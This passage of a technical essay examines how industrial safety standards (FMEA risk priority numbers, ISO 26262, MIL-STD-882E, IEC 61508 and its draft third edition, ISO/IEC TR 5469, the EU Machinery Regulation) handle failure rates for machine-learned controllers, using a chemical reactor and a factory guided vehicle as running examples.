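These results follow from multiplying numbers that only express an order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains the problem using a standard classification of scales. Lengths and probabilities are on ratio scales, so one value can meaningfully be twice another. Ratings from 1 to 10 are on an ordinal scale, like places in a race, and multiplying them has no clear meaning. In the reactor example, the RPN treats the spoiled batch as four times as frequent as the runaway, because 8 is four times 2. If each step on the occurrence scale stands for a threefold increase in frequency, the spoiled batch is actually 3⁶, or 729, times as frequent. The severity ratings distort the comparison in the other direction, by making a death only a little over three times as bad as a spoiled batch, and there is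 no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

When every step on a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, the ratings should be added, because adding them multiplies the underlying quantities, as with logarithms. The 2018 edition of IEC 60812, the international FMEA standard, includes an additive version for such cases. It gives the runaway a score of 10 + 2 + 6 = 18 and the spoiled batch 16, which is a sensible order. The sum has no gaps, whereas 88% of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can never occur as an RPN. But ties are more common, with up to 75 combinations sharing a total. The sum also assumes that one step means the same on all three scales, so that, for example, a tenfold rise in frequency is as bad as a tenfold rise in harm.

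Krisper objects to the detection factor because better detection lowers the RPN while the hazard remains the same. The objection is only partly fair, because an operator who notices a rising temperature can open the coolant valve and prevent the accident. But the benefit depends on whether the operator has time to act, and Emert and colleagues note that assessors disagree about when an error counts as detected in time. For a learned controller, the detection rating is close to a guess. A routine test will find a stuck valve, but a network that reacts too slowly to an unfamiliar ingredient seems to work normally until that ingredient arrives.

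### Classes that do without a failure rate

Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024), in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, explain why likelihood is hard to rate for AI. Engineers often consider the failure rate of ordinary software impossible to quantify, because such software fails through design errors rather than wear. An AI component performs statistically, so the idea of a failure probability at least makes sense, but many of its failures will come from situations its developers did not foresee. Two widely used schemes avoid the problem by leaving the component's failure rate out of the classification.

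To set the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) of ISO 26262, car makers rate a hazard's severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4, and controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that the people involved can hardly avoid the harm. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Adding the ratings makes more sense than multiplying them because the scales are roughly logarithmic. Suddenly steering out of the lane on a motorway might score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, however rarely the steering fails. The level determines how carefully the developers must work, and they can assign it before they train the network.

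The ratings are still open to argument, and Krisper gives exposure as an example. Level 2 covers situations that most drivers encounter a few times a year, and level 3 covers those that an average driver encounters once a month or more. A situation that arises six times a year doesn't clearly fit either level. Lowering a rating by one point can move a function from ASIL D to C, which Krisper says halves the development effort, so a manufacturer has a strong reason to argue for the lower rating.

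American military developers follow MIL-STD-882E, whose current edition is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). According to a passage of the standard quoted by LDRA, a supplier of software-testing tools, the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be determined from historical data. Developers therefore combine the severity of the possible accident with a software control category, which expresses how much the software can do on its own. The categories are autonomous (1), semi-autonomous (2), redundant and fault-tolerant (3), and influential (4). The combination gives a criticality index, which determines how much analysis and testing the software needs.

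Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, found that this scheme does not work at its strictest level. If a failure could be catastrophic and the software is in category 1 or 2, the index is 1, and developers must analyse the code. One required test checks that each condition in the program's decisions can change the outcome. A trained network has no such written decisions, so its developers probably cannot complete the analysis. Nagy and colleagues recommend giving the AI less control until better analysis techniques exist. In the reactor, a learned controller with no backup would be in category 1. An independent trip could move it to category 3 and so to index 2, which does not require the code analysis.

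A presentation to the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, proposed a way to check the category. Analysts assume that the software always fails and calculate how likely the accident then becomes. If the probability stays low, other parts of the system are providing protection. This method requires failure rates for everything except the software.

Both schemes sort failures into the cells of a grid, which can also rank them wrongly. Krisper repeats an example based on MIL-STD-882C, an earlier edition of the military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the highest frequency rating, but each small spill is rated negligible and the large one marginal or critical, so the first leak is classed as a medium risk and the second as a high one. Over a week, the first leak releases 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than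 five times as much as the second.

### The HSE's guided vehicle

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has funded an attempt to adapt the traditional methods to AI. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025) applied them to a small self-driving vehicle that carries materials between machines in a factory. An AI system makes all the vehicle's steering and speed decisions using cameras and lidar.

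Chambers began with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. A team goes through the plant part by part and combines each quantity, such as flow, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to find ways it could depart from the design. Chambers added guide words including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". "Misinterpretation" led to a scenario in which a vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space and hits someone. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, had earlier kept some of the old guide words but changed their meaning, so that "less" referred to too little data instead of too little water. Guide words adapted in these ways help a team consider failures that a list of broken parts would leave out.

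The scores are less convincing. In his FMECA, Chambers gave a misread scene an RPN of 315, contaminated training data 216, a path planner that cannot settle on a route 168, and a deliberate attack on the sensors 160. The attack is the only one with a severity of 10, but it ranks last because its occurrence rating is 2. How often attacks happen depends on who wants to harm the factory, which can't be determined from the vehicle's design.

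Chambers also estimated a frequency, using layer of protection analysis, which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each protective layer fails. He assumed that drift in the AI's performance causes a dangerous navigation error once in ten years. The four protective layers are an AI anomaly detector, a remote operator, a separate lidar system and an emergency stop button. With failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1, a collision would occur once in a million years, a tenth as often as the target allows.

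These figures are illustrative, but anyone can test the assumptions behind them, which an RPN does not allow. Chambers warns that the anomaly detector may fail together with the main AI if both learned from similar data. If the detector fails every time the main AI does, the collision frequency rises to once in 100,000 years, which is the target. The remote override and the stop button both need a person to react. If the same inattentive operator is responsible for both, the frequency rises to once in 10,000 years, ten times the target.

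Chambers left hardware faults out and called the method an initial step. He also cautioned that periodic reassessment can miss risks that change over time. The work does not necessarily represent HSE policy.

### How far a rough ranking can be trusted

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) describes the RPN as easy to apply but seriously flawed. Its defenders mostly accept both points. Ciani and colleagues compared several simple alternatives and found that each fixed some of the RPN's faults but left or worsened others, so they still consider the original suitable in many cases. They recommend scales of five levels or fewer, since engineers can rarely tell ten levels of severity apart. A team can rate dozens of failures in an afternoon, before there is a prototype to test. The ratings will usually separate the dangerous failures from the trivial ones, though the discussion that produces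 them may well be more useful than the numbers.

Emert and colleagues offer the most careful defence of these scores. They scored 44 possible failures in proton therapy, first with no patient-specific checks and then with each of three kinds of check. Checks based on the machine's log files reduced the total score by 40.3%, measurements by 34.7%, and a second dose calculation by 8.5%. They use the scores only to compare options within one workflow, rated consistently on the same scales, and do not claim that log-file checks would prevent 40% of the harm. They rely on patterns across many failures instead of the rank of any single one, and they reject fixed thresholds and comparisons between institutions.

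Krisper would go further and abandon ordinal scores. He wants experts to estimate ranges in real units and carry the uncertainty through the calculation. The disagreement is partly about what experts can do when they have little data. An engineer who can rate a failure 6 for occurrence presumably has some frequency in mind, and "between once a year and once in ten years" takes little longer to write down. For a new learned controller, a range that reflects what the engineer knows may be too wide to support a decision, but a score of 6 would hide that uncertainty.

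A ranking also leaves out any failure that isn't on its list. FMEA considers failures one at a time, so it tends to miss the accidents Diemert and Weber described, in which no part breaks. System-theoretic methods try to catch these. The ratings also stop being valid when the controller changes. A retrained network may fail more often on an old recipe, but its RPN will stay the same until somebody revises it.

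To decide how dependable its trip must be, the reactor company still needs to know how often the controller will let the temperature reach the limit. An RPN of 120 could mean once a year or once in ten years, and if it is once in ten years, a trip ten times less dependable would be enough.

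## Why industrial safety standards give no failure figure for learned behaviour

IEC 61508 looks like a more promising source than an RPN for the frequency the reactor company needs. The standard defines its integrity levels by failure figures, and chemical plants already buy sensors, valves and logic units with certificates that refer to it. The company might hope to get a certificate for the learned controller too, and take the frequency from that.

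No such number will be there, for reasons that form a short argument:

1. IEC 61508 calculates failure rates only for random hardware failures.
2. It treats software faults as systematic and, instead of giving them a rate, prescribes development methods that should keep them out.
3. Many of those methods need a specification written in advance and code that people can read.
4. Every later change to the software needs an impact analysis and renewed verification.

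If these premises are right, a company can follow the standard carefully and still have no failure rate for what its controller has learned. Each premise is broadly true but has exceptions, and engineers have tried to use some of those exceptions to get a failure rate.

### Failures with a rate and failures with a cause

A random hardware failure comes from a physical process such as wear or corrosion, and happens at an unpredictable time. But if ten in a thousand valves of one model seize every year, that share stays fairly stable while the manufacturing and the conditions of use stay the same. An analyst can therefore use that share as the model's failure rate in calculations.

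Suppose a dangerous fault that only a test can reveal occurs once in 200 years in the reactor trip's sensor, once in 2,000 years in its logic unit and once in 100 years in its valve. With yearly tests, their PFDs are about 0.0025, 0.00025 and 0.005. The trip fails if any of the three fails, so its PFD is the sum, roughly 0.008, which is in the SIL 2 band. The company can lower this by installing a second valve, so that either one is enough to stop the reaction. If the valves fail independently, the probability that both are stuck averages 0.01² ÷ 3, or about 0.00003, which is 150 times lower than for a single valve.

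This treatment does not work for systematic failures. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report that engineers usually call TR 5469, follows the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 in defining a systematic failure as one with a deterministic link to its cause, which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or similar factors can eliminate. If a programmer typed 110 °C as the trip limit instead of 100 °C, neither a second logic unit with the same program nor a new replacement will help.

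Engineers concentrated on random failures while safety functions consisted only of hardware. ISO/IEC recounts that their attention shifted to systematic failures when software took over these functions. They did not extend the probability calculation to systematic failures, whose probability "cannot in general be quantified" according to the draft third edition (IEC, 2025). Software instead receives a systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4, which expresses confidence that its developers have avoided and controlled systematic faults. Developers earn each level by using the methods that IEC lists for it.

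In the same sentence of the draft, IEC allows a company that meets all the requirements of the standard to claim that the safety function achieves its target failure figure. A trip with suitable hardware and SC 2 software may therefore count as having a PFD below 0.01, software included. Including the software in this figure is a convention. Nobody has measured the software's share, and IEC bases the requirements on judgement and on industry's practical experience, which comes overwhelmingly from programs that people wrote. A developer who cannot meet all the requirements is not entitled to make the claim.

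Systematic and random failures are also harder to separate than the standard implies. A valve that seizes because its designer chose the wrong seal has failed systematically, yet it may well be recorded alongside worn valves in maintenance records and so be counted in published failure rates. Conversely, a software fault can look random from outside. If the reactor's controller reacts too slowly to a contaminated ingredient, and a contaminated delivery arrives about once in three years, the controller will fail about once in three years. That frequency is reasonable, but it depends on the supplier as much as on the controller, and the formulas for random hardware failures don't account for it.

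### Methods for specified programs

Software development under IEC 61508 begins with a list of what the program must do. Developers design an architecture to meet these requirements, divide it into modules, write the code under rules that keep it readable, and test each module, then the modules together, then the finished program. At several of these steps, somebody compares the program with a document. They should notice the wrong trip limit because one of the documents gives the correct limit, 100 °C.

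A learned controller has no such chain of documents. ISO/IEC lists this missing specification as the first problem for verification, followed by the difficulty of separating one behaviour from another. An engineer can find the lines of an ordinary program that handle start-up and check them alone, but a neural network uses the same weights for starting a batch, cooling it normally and reacting to the first signs of a runaway.

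Some methods can still be applied to a neural network but are no longer useful. Testers of ordinary software measure what share of the program's statements and branches their tests have exercised, since an untested branch may hide a fault. The code that runs a neural network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions with very few branches, so tests on data from a few uneventful batches may well exercise every line. The developers would get a near-perfect coverage score without learning anything about the weights, which determine the network's behaviour.

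This obstacle doesn't apply to everything called AI. Where engineers understand the science behind a relationship, ISO/IEC expects a model of it to be transparent and complete enough to satisfy functional safety requirements. For example, if a reactor controller learns two coefficients of a heat-transfer equation from plant data, an engineer can compare both with the physics.

Developers can also specify the outcome they want, for instance that the temperature must stay below 90 °C, and a test can show a breach of that requirement. But they have no intermediate specifications linking the requirement to the weights. For example, no document gives the right coolant flow for a mixture at 84 °C that is warming by one degree a minute. Reviewers therefore cannot check the controller piece by piece and have to rely on tests of the whole controller, which in IEC's scheme are only the last of many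 checks.

An engineer can look at a trip limit and see that it is wrong, because the value has a meaning, but nobody can check a single weight this way. This is the problem with the objection that weights are just configuration data, like a trip limit or the range of a sensor. IEC has long accepted software that companies configure with data, and the 2025 draft of Part 3, which covers software, has a separate annex for data-driven systems.

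### Changes after release

Before developers change software already in service, they have to work out which modules the change affects. They then reverify the changed module and any others it could disturb. The 2010 edition highly recommends this impact analysis at every SIL. An ordinary repair leaves most of the program unaffected, so the analysis saves work.

Retraining changes nearly every weight, so developers who do an impact analysis will always conclude that the change affects everything, and they have to repeat the whole verification. This is expensive but possible for a network that they retrain every few months, particularly if they have automated most of the tests. But a controller that learns online and updates itself after each of 500 batches a year would need 500 impact analyses a year. ISO/IEC warns that continuous improvement of a model undermines its verification, because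 the model's behaviour moves away from what the testers examined.

Diemert and Weber's Type I adaptations avoid this problem. A controller that switches between approved gains is doing what engineers specified, so nobody has modified it. This works because an engineer can examine a single gain. With 10,000 learned weights, an engineer could infer very little about their combined behaviour from limits on each one.

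### What the 2010 edition says about AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still current, does not forbid AI, although engineers often think it does. Its table of software architecture techniques marks "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as NR ("not recommended") at SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4, and makes no recommendation either way at SIL 1. Developers may still use an NR technique if they justify it and the assessor agrees. Dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself after a fault, has the same ratings.

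In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband and Schäbe argue that this entry does not apply to a learned controller. Braband works for the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland, so both know how assessors read such tables. They think IEC meant AI that makes a control system unpredictable by reacting to its faults. AI that does the controlling is, in their view, simply a feature of the system.

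The standard's explanatory note supports them. It recommends AI for tasks such as forecasting faults, on the ground that "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications". This fits the expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules people wrote down. A neural network is nearly the opposite, since developers train it because they have no complete specification.

If the argument is right and the entry doesn't cover learned controllers, the table neither forbids nor recommends them. However, every other software requirement still applies, so a developer who wants SIL 3 for a network still has to produce the specification, the design documents and the module tests.

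A similar entry has caused confusion on the railways. According to *Railway Applications*, an iTeh Standards notice about the European standard for railway software, a working group is preparing an amendment to clarify that the table covers the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. The group also wants to give examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical. This should encourage developers who were avoiding AI unnecessarily, but it won't help those who want to use a neural network for a safety-critical function such as braking.

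### Proven in use

Under IEC 61508, a company can still use a component whose development doesn't meet the standard's rules if it shows that the component is "proven in use", meaning that experience with one specific configuration shows dangerous systematic faults to be unlikely enough for the required SIL. This is the biggest exception to the view that systematic failures can't be quantified. The argument is statistical and, at least in principle, doesn't depend on how the software was written, so a learned controller would seem an ideal candidate.

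Most learned controllers do not meet the conditions for using operating experience as evidence. The function must be restricted and specified, the records must be good enough to catch the failures that occurred, and the earlier conditions of use must be the same as, or very close to, the intended ones. Experience also counts only for the configuration that produced it. Retraining a network creates a new configuration, so experience from before the retraining no longer counts. A new recipe may change the conditions of use enough to have the same effect.

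Braband and Schäbe put the minimum operating experience at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The SIL 4 figure looks too low, because the limits for SIL 4 are a thousand times stricter than those for SIL 1, and the same rule would give 3 billion hours. Even 3 million hours would take one reactor 342 years, or a hundred reactors with identical controllers more than three years. Braband and Schäbe report that such totals are hard to reach in practice, and conclude that assessors will have to analyse the model itself.

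IEC seems to want to keep the route available for ordinary software. In the 2025 draft of Part 3, it has incorporated a separate specification on reusing existing software and extended it to cover the two highest systematic capabilities.

### Three classes and six usage levels

When ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, they noted that mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI and that some explicitly prohibited it. As a technical report, TR 5469 sets no requirements, but it introduced a classification that IEC has since included in its draft of IEC 61508.

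The classes depend on whether engineers have methods to deal with a technology, not on how much damage it could do. Class I is AI technology that developers can build and review using existing standards. Existing standards do not fully cover class II, but developers can identify other methods that provide the necessary properties. For class III, no adequate set of methods is known. A technology can therefore move from class III to class II without changing, if somebody finds a way to verify it.

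The controller with two fitted coefficients would belong in class I. A frozen network with three inputs is probably class II, since testers can explore most of its input range. A large network that updates its own weights after every batch looks like class III. These are judgements, and two assessors could easily disagree about the frozen network.

For technology that the existing standards do not cover directly, ISO/IEC divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, deriving a model from the data and from human knowledge, and using the model to produce outputs. At each stage, developers decide which properties they need, choose methods that provide them and set acceptance criteria. Developers can then argue that they have dealt with the known problems, but the procedure includes no way to convert that argument into a number of failures per hour.

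The usage levels describe what the AI does in relation to the safety function. The examples apply them to the reactor.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide what the safety function does | A network decides when to trip the reactor |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make that decision | A network checks whether the trip's sensor is healthy |
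| B1 | Development tool whose decisions can pass automatically into the safety function | A tool writes the trip's program |
| B2 | Development tool whose decisions cannot do so | A tool suggests test cases, which engineers review |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The learned controller sets the coolant flow and so affects how often the trip has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A network forecasts sales on a separate computer |

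Although the learned controller is at level C, far from A1, it can make the trip inadequate without altering it. The company tolerates a fatal accident once in 100,000 years, and somebody is within range 10% of the time, so it can tolerate a burst vessel once in 10,000 years. If the temperature reaches the limit once in a hundred years, the trip must fail on no more than one demand in a hundred, and the trip calculated above, with its PFD of 0.008, is good enough. If a retrained version of the controller lets the temperature reach the limit once in ten years, the trip must fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, and its PFD is nearly eight times too high.

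The calculation depends on how often demands occur, and the classification does not give that frequency. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of IEC 61508, does not give it either. It only limits how reliable a company may assume an ordinary controller to be.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

In the 2025 draft of Part 1 (general requirements), IEC applies the standard to class I algorithms without conditions. It allows class II algorithms only with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not allow class III algorithms, but according to a note, the concept of a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs algorithms of any class.

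That note is easy to misread. Suppose a supplier sells a computer for neural networks with a PFH of 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is in the SIL 2 band. The figure covers the chance that a random fault in the computer dangerously corrupts the calculation. If the computer works perfectly but the network sets the coolant flow too low because its training data did not include this mixture, the figure does not cover the resulting runaway. The supplier could truthfully advertise "SIL 2 hardware for AI", and a buyer could easily conclude that the AI was SIL 2. In the same draft, IEC says that applying the standard to part of a safety function does not give that part a final SIL.

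The drafts do not quite agree. The scope of Part 3 lists classes I, II and III together, with no condition on class II beyond notes that refer the reader to TR 5469 and the TS 22440 series. Read literally, the software rules would cover algorithms that the general rules leave out. This may be just a slip, because the two drafts also give different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes. One of the numbers in Part 1 leads, in IEC's draft of Part 4, to a definition about checking the output of software tools.

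Whichever wording IEC keeps, the new edition will contain few or no AI methods of its own. IEC explains in the foreword to the draft of Part 3 that its AI requirements consist of references to outside guidance.

IEC registered the final text of Part 3 for approval on 1 June 2026. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, according to a listing of IEC projects, which gave no result and still showed the edition in development. Voting on Part 5, which covers methods for determining SILs, closed the same day. *Standards Development*, a page from the 61508 Association, a British industry body, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The page is out of date on some earlier steps, but its publication date is consistent with a November vote. The public summary of the final Part 1 still mentions a clarification on AI but does not repeat the clause on class II, so the published wording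 could differ from the draft.

TS 22440 is not finished either. Its first part will set requirements for AI within a safety function, for conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, and for AI as a development tool, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards institute. BSI, the British standards body, describes the series as applicable to all types of AI, with details specific to machine learning. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, will contain examples. Its voting and comment period closed on 10 April 2026, and it was still a project in June. If IEC publishes its new edition first and keeps the clause on class II, developers will have to meet additional requirements that are not yet final.

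### Proposals for an AI integrity level

The existing safety integrity levels (SILs) are enough to specify what a learned safety function has to achieve, but the difficulty is showing that a neural network achieves it. Braband and Schäbe point out that hazard analysts treat a control system as a black box, so the required SIL is the same whether the system uses relays or a neural network.

In 2019 the German safety engineer Henrik Putzer proposed a measure for AI called λAI, meant to play a role similar to that of the hardware failure rate, which is usually written λ. Braband and Schäbe object that he gave no concise definition. This matters because a rate is useless until someone states what counts as a failure, whether failures are counted per hour or per decision, and what mix of situations the rate assumes. For the reactor's controller, a λAI measured on ordinary batches could be a hundred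 times too low for a difficult recipe.

Their own, more precise proposal is to treat machine learning as a form of statistics, in which the system fits a function to sample data and will sometimes be wrong. If the error probability is predictable, assessors can count it against the failure budget that IEC 61508 allows for random hardware failures.

They demonstrate this on a classifier that sorts objects into two groups by a single measurement. A reactor version would be a monitor that recognises a runaway by how fast the temperature rises, and raises the alarm above some threshold. The monitor misses a runaway if the temperature rises more slowly than that. SIL 1 allows a PFD of up to 0.1. Braband and Schäbe give half of this to the hardware and half to the algorithm, and divide the algorithm's half again:

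0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125

Here α is the probability of a dangerous misclassification. It depends on the mean and spread of the measurements, which the system has to learn from a sample. Braband and Schäbe replace both with pessimistic bounds, and the term 2γ allows for the chance that either true value lies outside its bound.

If the rates of temperature rise follow a normal distribution, α = 0.025 means setting the threshold about two standard deviations below the average for runaways. The same division for SIL 4, where the limit is 0.0001, gives α = 0.000025 and a threshold about four standard deviations below the average. Many measurements follow a normal curve reasonably well up to two standard deviations from the mean. But only one runaway in 40,000 would fall below the SIL 4 threshold, and no company will ever have enough data to check the curve that far out, so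 the SIL 4 figure would come almost entirely from the assumption that the distribution is normal.

Braband and Schäbe call the example academic and admit that it assumes the true model is known. They then challenge other researchers with a problem in which points in a plane belong to two groups and nothing is known about what produced them. The researchers must state which assumptions would allow a safety argument that satisfies a standard, and how to check those assumptions in practice. If nobody can do this, Braband and Schäbe argue, at least some kinds of AI are unfit for safety functions.

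Counting learned errors in the random budget also causes a problem. Unlike a sensor's failure rate, the monitor's error rate could easily jump if the plant changed suppliers and the new ingredient made runaways start more slowly. The certificate would still show a total of 0.05, but that figure would be for the old mixture.

Diemert and different co-authors took another approach in 2023, proposing integrity levels for AI, or AI-SILs. Their method first separates the AI components of a function from the conventional ones. It then combines the function's SIL with the complexity of the AI's input and the unpredictability of its output to determine how rigorously the developers must work. At the same SIL, a reactor controller with three numerical inputs would need less rigour than a guided vehicle with cameras.

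This is a sensible way to distribute effort, and it is close in spirit to the original SILs. But complexity is a poor guide to how often a system fails. The reactor's three inputs are simple, yet a network can still respond to them disastrously near runaway, where a small error in the coolant flow has large effects. An AI-SIL is a required class, so developers who have done the required work still have no failure rate.

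The self-enforcing network model of 2024 uses a small neural network to assess AI systems. Experts extract the important requirements from the safety standards and decide how completely a system at each SIL should fulfil them. A developer then enters how far a new system fulfils each requirement, and the network outputs the SIL that the answers most resemble and the requirements that most influenced the result. The network has learned from the experts' opinions and contains no records of failures. It may be useful as a checklist, especially for finding weak points early. However, resemblance is a strange criterion for safety, because a system could match the SIL 3 pattern on nearly every requirement and still lack the one that would have prevented an accident.

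### Standards for cars

Car makers have gone furthest in treating a function that works as designed but is inadequate as a separate safety problem. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, because the specification has gaps or the function performs too poorly for the situation. A typical case is a working camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. Another would be the reactor's network cooling an unfamiliar mixture too late. Developers following the standard search for such situations and set a criterion for how much risk may remain.

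ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is specifically about AI in road vehicles. It extends the approach of ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to how developers collect data, train a model and monitor it in use, and calls for a safety argument based on the evidence. ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 both fit learned behaviour much better than IEC 61508 does. A developer following them may well set a numerical target, such as a maximum rate of missed pedestrians. But the developer has to choose the target and find the evidence for it, since neither document gives a failure rate for systems that comply.

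### EU law on self-evolving safety components

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, counts software that performs a safety function as a safety component, even when sold separately from any machine. If such a component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning and ensures a safety function, its manufacturer may not certify it without the involvement of a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The same applies to machinery with a built-in system of this kind, but only for that system.

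The regulation also requires that self-evolving control systems with some autonomy not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Where software ensures a safety function, it must be possible to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer has to provide for keeping these data for a year. The manufacturer must also establish the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.

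On Chambers's guided vehicle, a network that decides when to brake for people would therefore need an outside assessment if it counts as self-evolving, a term the regulation doesn't define. A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly qualifies. If the manufacturer froze the network before delivery, the network evolved only during training, and a manufacturer that wants to avoid assessment by the notified body has a reason to argue that this doesn't count.

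## Whether a learned controller has a failure probability

None of these standards and laws supplies the failure figure that the reactor company wants, and some engineers doubt that such a figure exists. A frozen controller normally contains nothing random, so it is not obvious what a probability of failure could mean for it. If, forty minutes into the batch, the mixture is at 84 °C and warming by one degree a minute, the network sets the same coolant flow today as it did last month, and if that flow was too low last month, it is still too low.

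Engineers argued long ago about whether ordinary software has a failure probability. An early practitioner interviewed in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) recalls that many experts considered software failure deterministic, because it results from somebody's mistake in the code. Contractors went further and said their software did not fail.

### Where chance comes in

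Software is usually said to have a failure probability because the situations it meets vary by chance. A fault does no harm until an input that triggers it arrives. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* argues that nobody knows when that will next happen, so the time of the next failure is uncertain even though the failure is systematic.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes this as a formula for a frozen network:

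*p* = Σ 1(*x*) × Pr(*x*), summed over all possible inputs *x*

Pr(*x*) is the probability that the network receives the input *x*. Together, these probabilities form the operational profile, the probability distribution of the situations a system encounters in use. The indicator 1(*x*) equals 1 if the network responds wrongly to *x* and 0 if it responds correctly. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the same sum as a simplified PFD for safety software.

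Suppose 0.2% of the reactor's batches contain a contaminated ingredient, the cooling water is warm for 30% of batches, and the two are unrelated. The frozen controller can handle either problem alone but not both together.

| Batch | Pr(*x*) | 1(*x*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ingredients, cold water | 0.6986 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean ingredients, warm water | 0.2994 | 0 | 0 |
| Contaminated ingredient, cold water | 0.0014 | 0 | 0 |
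| Contaminated ingredient, warm water | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.0006 |

The controller fails in 6 batches out of 10,000. If the company switches to a supplier whose deliveries are contaminated twice as often, the figure doubles, although the controller is the same. If contaminated deliveries arrive only in summer, when the water is always warm, the figure rises to 20 in 10,000, although neither contamination nor warm water has become more common.

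A failure probability therefore has no meaning without a profile. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, illustrates this with a healthy man of 60 about to take two steps forward. He will almost certainly die if he is on the parapet of a 50-storey building and almost certainly survive if he is on his own lawn, while at a tram stop his chance of dying depends on the trams.

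Each of the table's four rows also groups together situations that can differ. Two contaminated batches may start at slightly different temperatures, and the network may handle one but not the other. Zhao calls for a separate estimate of how often a system succeeds across variants of what looks like a single situation. He cites an experiment in which a language model's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points depending on how the researchers formatted the same questions. With such an estimate, a table like the one above would show a fraction between 0 and 1 instead of the indicator.

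### Chance in the world and doubt about the controller

The two factors in the sum are uncertain for different reasons. Chance determines which batch comes next (aleatory uncertainty). The network's response to that batch is already either correct or incorrect, but nobody has checked every case (epistemic uncertainty). Paté-Cornell illustrated the distinction with a die.

Suppose two engineers each give a 1% chance that their reactor's next batch will overheat. The first knows that her controller mishandles one ingredient, which is in 1% of batches. The second thinks his controller probably works perfectly, but that there is a 1% chance it has a flaw that makes every batch overheat. Over 500 batches, the first should expect about five to overheat, while the second will see either none or all 500 overheat. If his company has installed the same controller at a hundred plants, either all of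 them have the flaw or none do.

Only the first engineer's 1% is a failure probability in Pai's sense. The second engineer's 1% is a degree of belief about the failure probability, and he could remove most of the doubt by running a few batches under supervision. A careful engineer would state the two separately, for example by claiming 95% confidence that the controller fails in at most one batch in 1,000.

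### Accuracy scores

Developers usually report a network's accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right. Pai proves that for a network that gives yes-or-no answers, the failure probability equals 1 minus the accuracy, provided that every wrong answer counts as one failure and the cases follow the operational profile. A finite test set gives only an estimate of this probability.

Test sets often don't follow the profile. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who counts correctly will measure an accuracy of 94% with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with 100 cats and 900 dogs. Wiesbrock takes Germany to have three dogs for every four cats, which gives an accuracy of 90.7% there.

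Errors also differ in importance, and Braband and Schäbe warn that counting them is not enough. A reactor controller whose coolant flow is always 1% too low may never cause a failure. Another that matches the ideal flow except in the last minutes before a runaway would score better on almost any test set.

Counting faults is no better, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults prevents one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that appears every five years prevents ten. One wrong response therefore proves that the failure probability is above zero but, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out, gives no information about its size.

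### From decisions to hours

Suppose the reactor's controller sets the coolant flow ten times a second and gets 1 decision in 10,000 wrong. It makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so on average 3.6 of them are wrong. The highest failure rate SIL 1 allows is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If every wrong decision were a dangerous failure, the controller's failure rate would be 360,000 times that limit.

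But a tenth of a second of low coolant flow does nothing to a vessel full of liquid. Suppose the reactor gets into danger only if the flow stays too low for 30 seconds without a break, which takes 300 wrong decisions in a row. If each decision were wrong independently of the others, the probability of 300 in a row would be

(1/10,000)³⁰⁰ = 10⁻¹²⁰⁰

No machine is that safe. The calculation treats the errors in successive decisions as independent, but the temperature hardly changes in a tenth of a second, so the network receives nearly the same measurements and makes nearly the same mistake for as long as the situation lasts. A controller that has been wrong for 29 seconds will therefore very probably be wrong for the thirtieth.

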